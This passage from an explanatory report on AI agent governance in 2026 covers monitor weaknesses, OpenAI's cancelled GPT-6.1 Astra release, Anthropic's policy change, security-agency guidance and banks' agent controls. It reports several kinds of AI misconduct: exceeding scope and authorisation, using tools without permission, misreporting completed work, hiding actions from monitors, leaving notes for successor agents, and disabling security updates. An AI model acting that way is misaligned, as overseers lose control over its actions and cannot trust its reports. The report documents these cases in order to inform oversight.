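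On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research described several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's monitoring during a pilot review earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

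OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, states that the company's training environments for frontier models no longer connect to the live internet. Once employees start using a new model for their own work, however, the model may get access to the internet, company messages and code. OpenAI then has to rely more on the model's training and on monitoring, like any business that connects an agent to its real systems.

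### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. This decision was separate from the pause, since the model that had reached the internet was a different one. The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation, or on telling users what work it had done.

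In testing, the model sometimes continued without asking permission or used outside tools when doing so could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. These faults matter more for office software than an ability to attack browsers. An invoice agent with the same faults might renew the document-signing contract and then report that it had only paid the invoices. A supervisor relying on that report would have no reason to check further.

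The model had also become less "lazy", meaning it was less likely to stop before finishing a task. Jain said it was hard to train an agent to push through obstacles without it also going beyond its limits. OpenAI had encountered a similar problem before. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how the company suspended staff access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that existing tests had not revealed. OpenAI restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring of whole runs.

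The cancellation applied only to GPT-6.1 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, and AISI has already tested GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Anthropic's abandoned pledge

Earlier versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

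The argument for the change is that a careful developer who stops alone leaves AI development to less careful ones and may make nobody safer. Against this, the objection is that the new policy no longer requires a pause when a rival is close behind, which is when developers are most tempted to cut corners. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, headlined its article "The end of voluntary pauses".

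OpenAI paused twice within months, and in August Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Each company decided for itself when to stop and when to resume. Outsiders could have held them to a pledge made in advance. Both companies have since called for the whole industry to slow down, which fits Anthropic's reasoning, since a shared pause would set each company back less than pausing alone.

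### Advice from six security agencies

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026) gives organisations much stricter advice than the developers do. Six agencies wrote the guidance, which sorts the risks into five categories.

| Category | The agencies' example |
|---|---|
| Privilege | A procurement agent has far more access than its work requires |
| Design and configuration | A support agent keeps relying on old permission decisions after an attacker takes over a connected scheduling tool |
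| Behaviour | An agent told to keep a system running disables security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | Agents keep passing unclear tasks to one another until the system is overloaded, then accept one another's invented results |
| Accountability | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and nobody can tell which one caused it |

In the procurement example, a company has an agent approve purchases and write to vendors. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to trust the agent's output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool the agent uses, which is enough to let the attacker change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look normal because every action appears under the agent's identity.

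Each mistake in the procurement example is familiar from ordinary IT, and the agencies want companies to manage agents within their existing security programmes. They also write that poor control of privileges can turn a faulty agent's impact from minor to "catastrophic". They seem to mean catastrophic for the organisation, since nothing in the example comes close to mass casualties.

The agencies want organisations to limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest checking whether a repetitive task is necessary before automating it. A refund agent with a low cap might meet the task restriction. The procurement agent would not, however well the company configured it, because contracts and large payments are sensitive and not low-risk.

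Actual use of agents only partly follows the agencies' advice, and banks follow it even less. Most of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample scored low for risk, but some retrieved patients' medical records. The agencies themselves note that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

### How American banks responded

Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), a Reuters report from 23 November, says all major US banks use agents, including in payments and wealth management. After the Hugging Face breach, several large and mid-sized banks set up teams to look for similar weaknesses in their own systems, and tightened the limits on agents they had built:

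- They separate agents from critical systems and restrict their credentials.
- They limit how long an agent can run and how much work it can do.
- They keep passwords and activity records out of agents' reach, so that an agent cannot alter the evidence of what it did.
- They are reviewing "kill switches" that would disconnect an agent and identify any processes it had started.
- They are testing backup procedures for work such as loan processing and fraud detection, in case they have to shut an agent down.

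The limit on running time is unusual. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours to take over AISI's simulated company network, so a two-hour limit would interrupt most attacks of that length. The limit would work less well if one agent could leave notes for the next, as OpenAI's agents did. The backup procedures address a separate worry about dependence on agents.

The report relies on unnamed sources and attributes some of the measures to only one of them, so it does not show how many banks have adopted each. No bank had suffered such an incident. The banks were responding to what had happened with an AI developer's experimental models, which ran with fewer safeguards than its products. They evidently thought the lesson applied to them, but they kept using agents in payments. They are stricter with outside agents, which they had already been blocking from making transactions in customers'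 accounts.

### What the law requires

Most of these restrictions are voluntary.

| Measure | Legal force |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's limits on Astra, its pauses and the cancelled release | The company's own decisions |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks | Each company writes its own, but California requires large developers to publish and follow one |
| White House accord of September 2026 | None |
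| The six agencies' guidance | None |
| Banks' limits on their agents | Internal rules, though regulators can examine how a bank manages its risks |

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

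California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it and report critical safety incidents to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Because each developer writes its own framework, it can remove a promise if it publishes the new version and explains the change. The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but neither law limits the size of the refunds a shop's agent may issue.

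A court could make a voluntary restriction binding. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a state court to bar OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. He argues that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, should support the request if he meant what he said about slowing down.

In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that rules for governing agents are only beginning to emerge. They think that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to use them.
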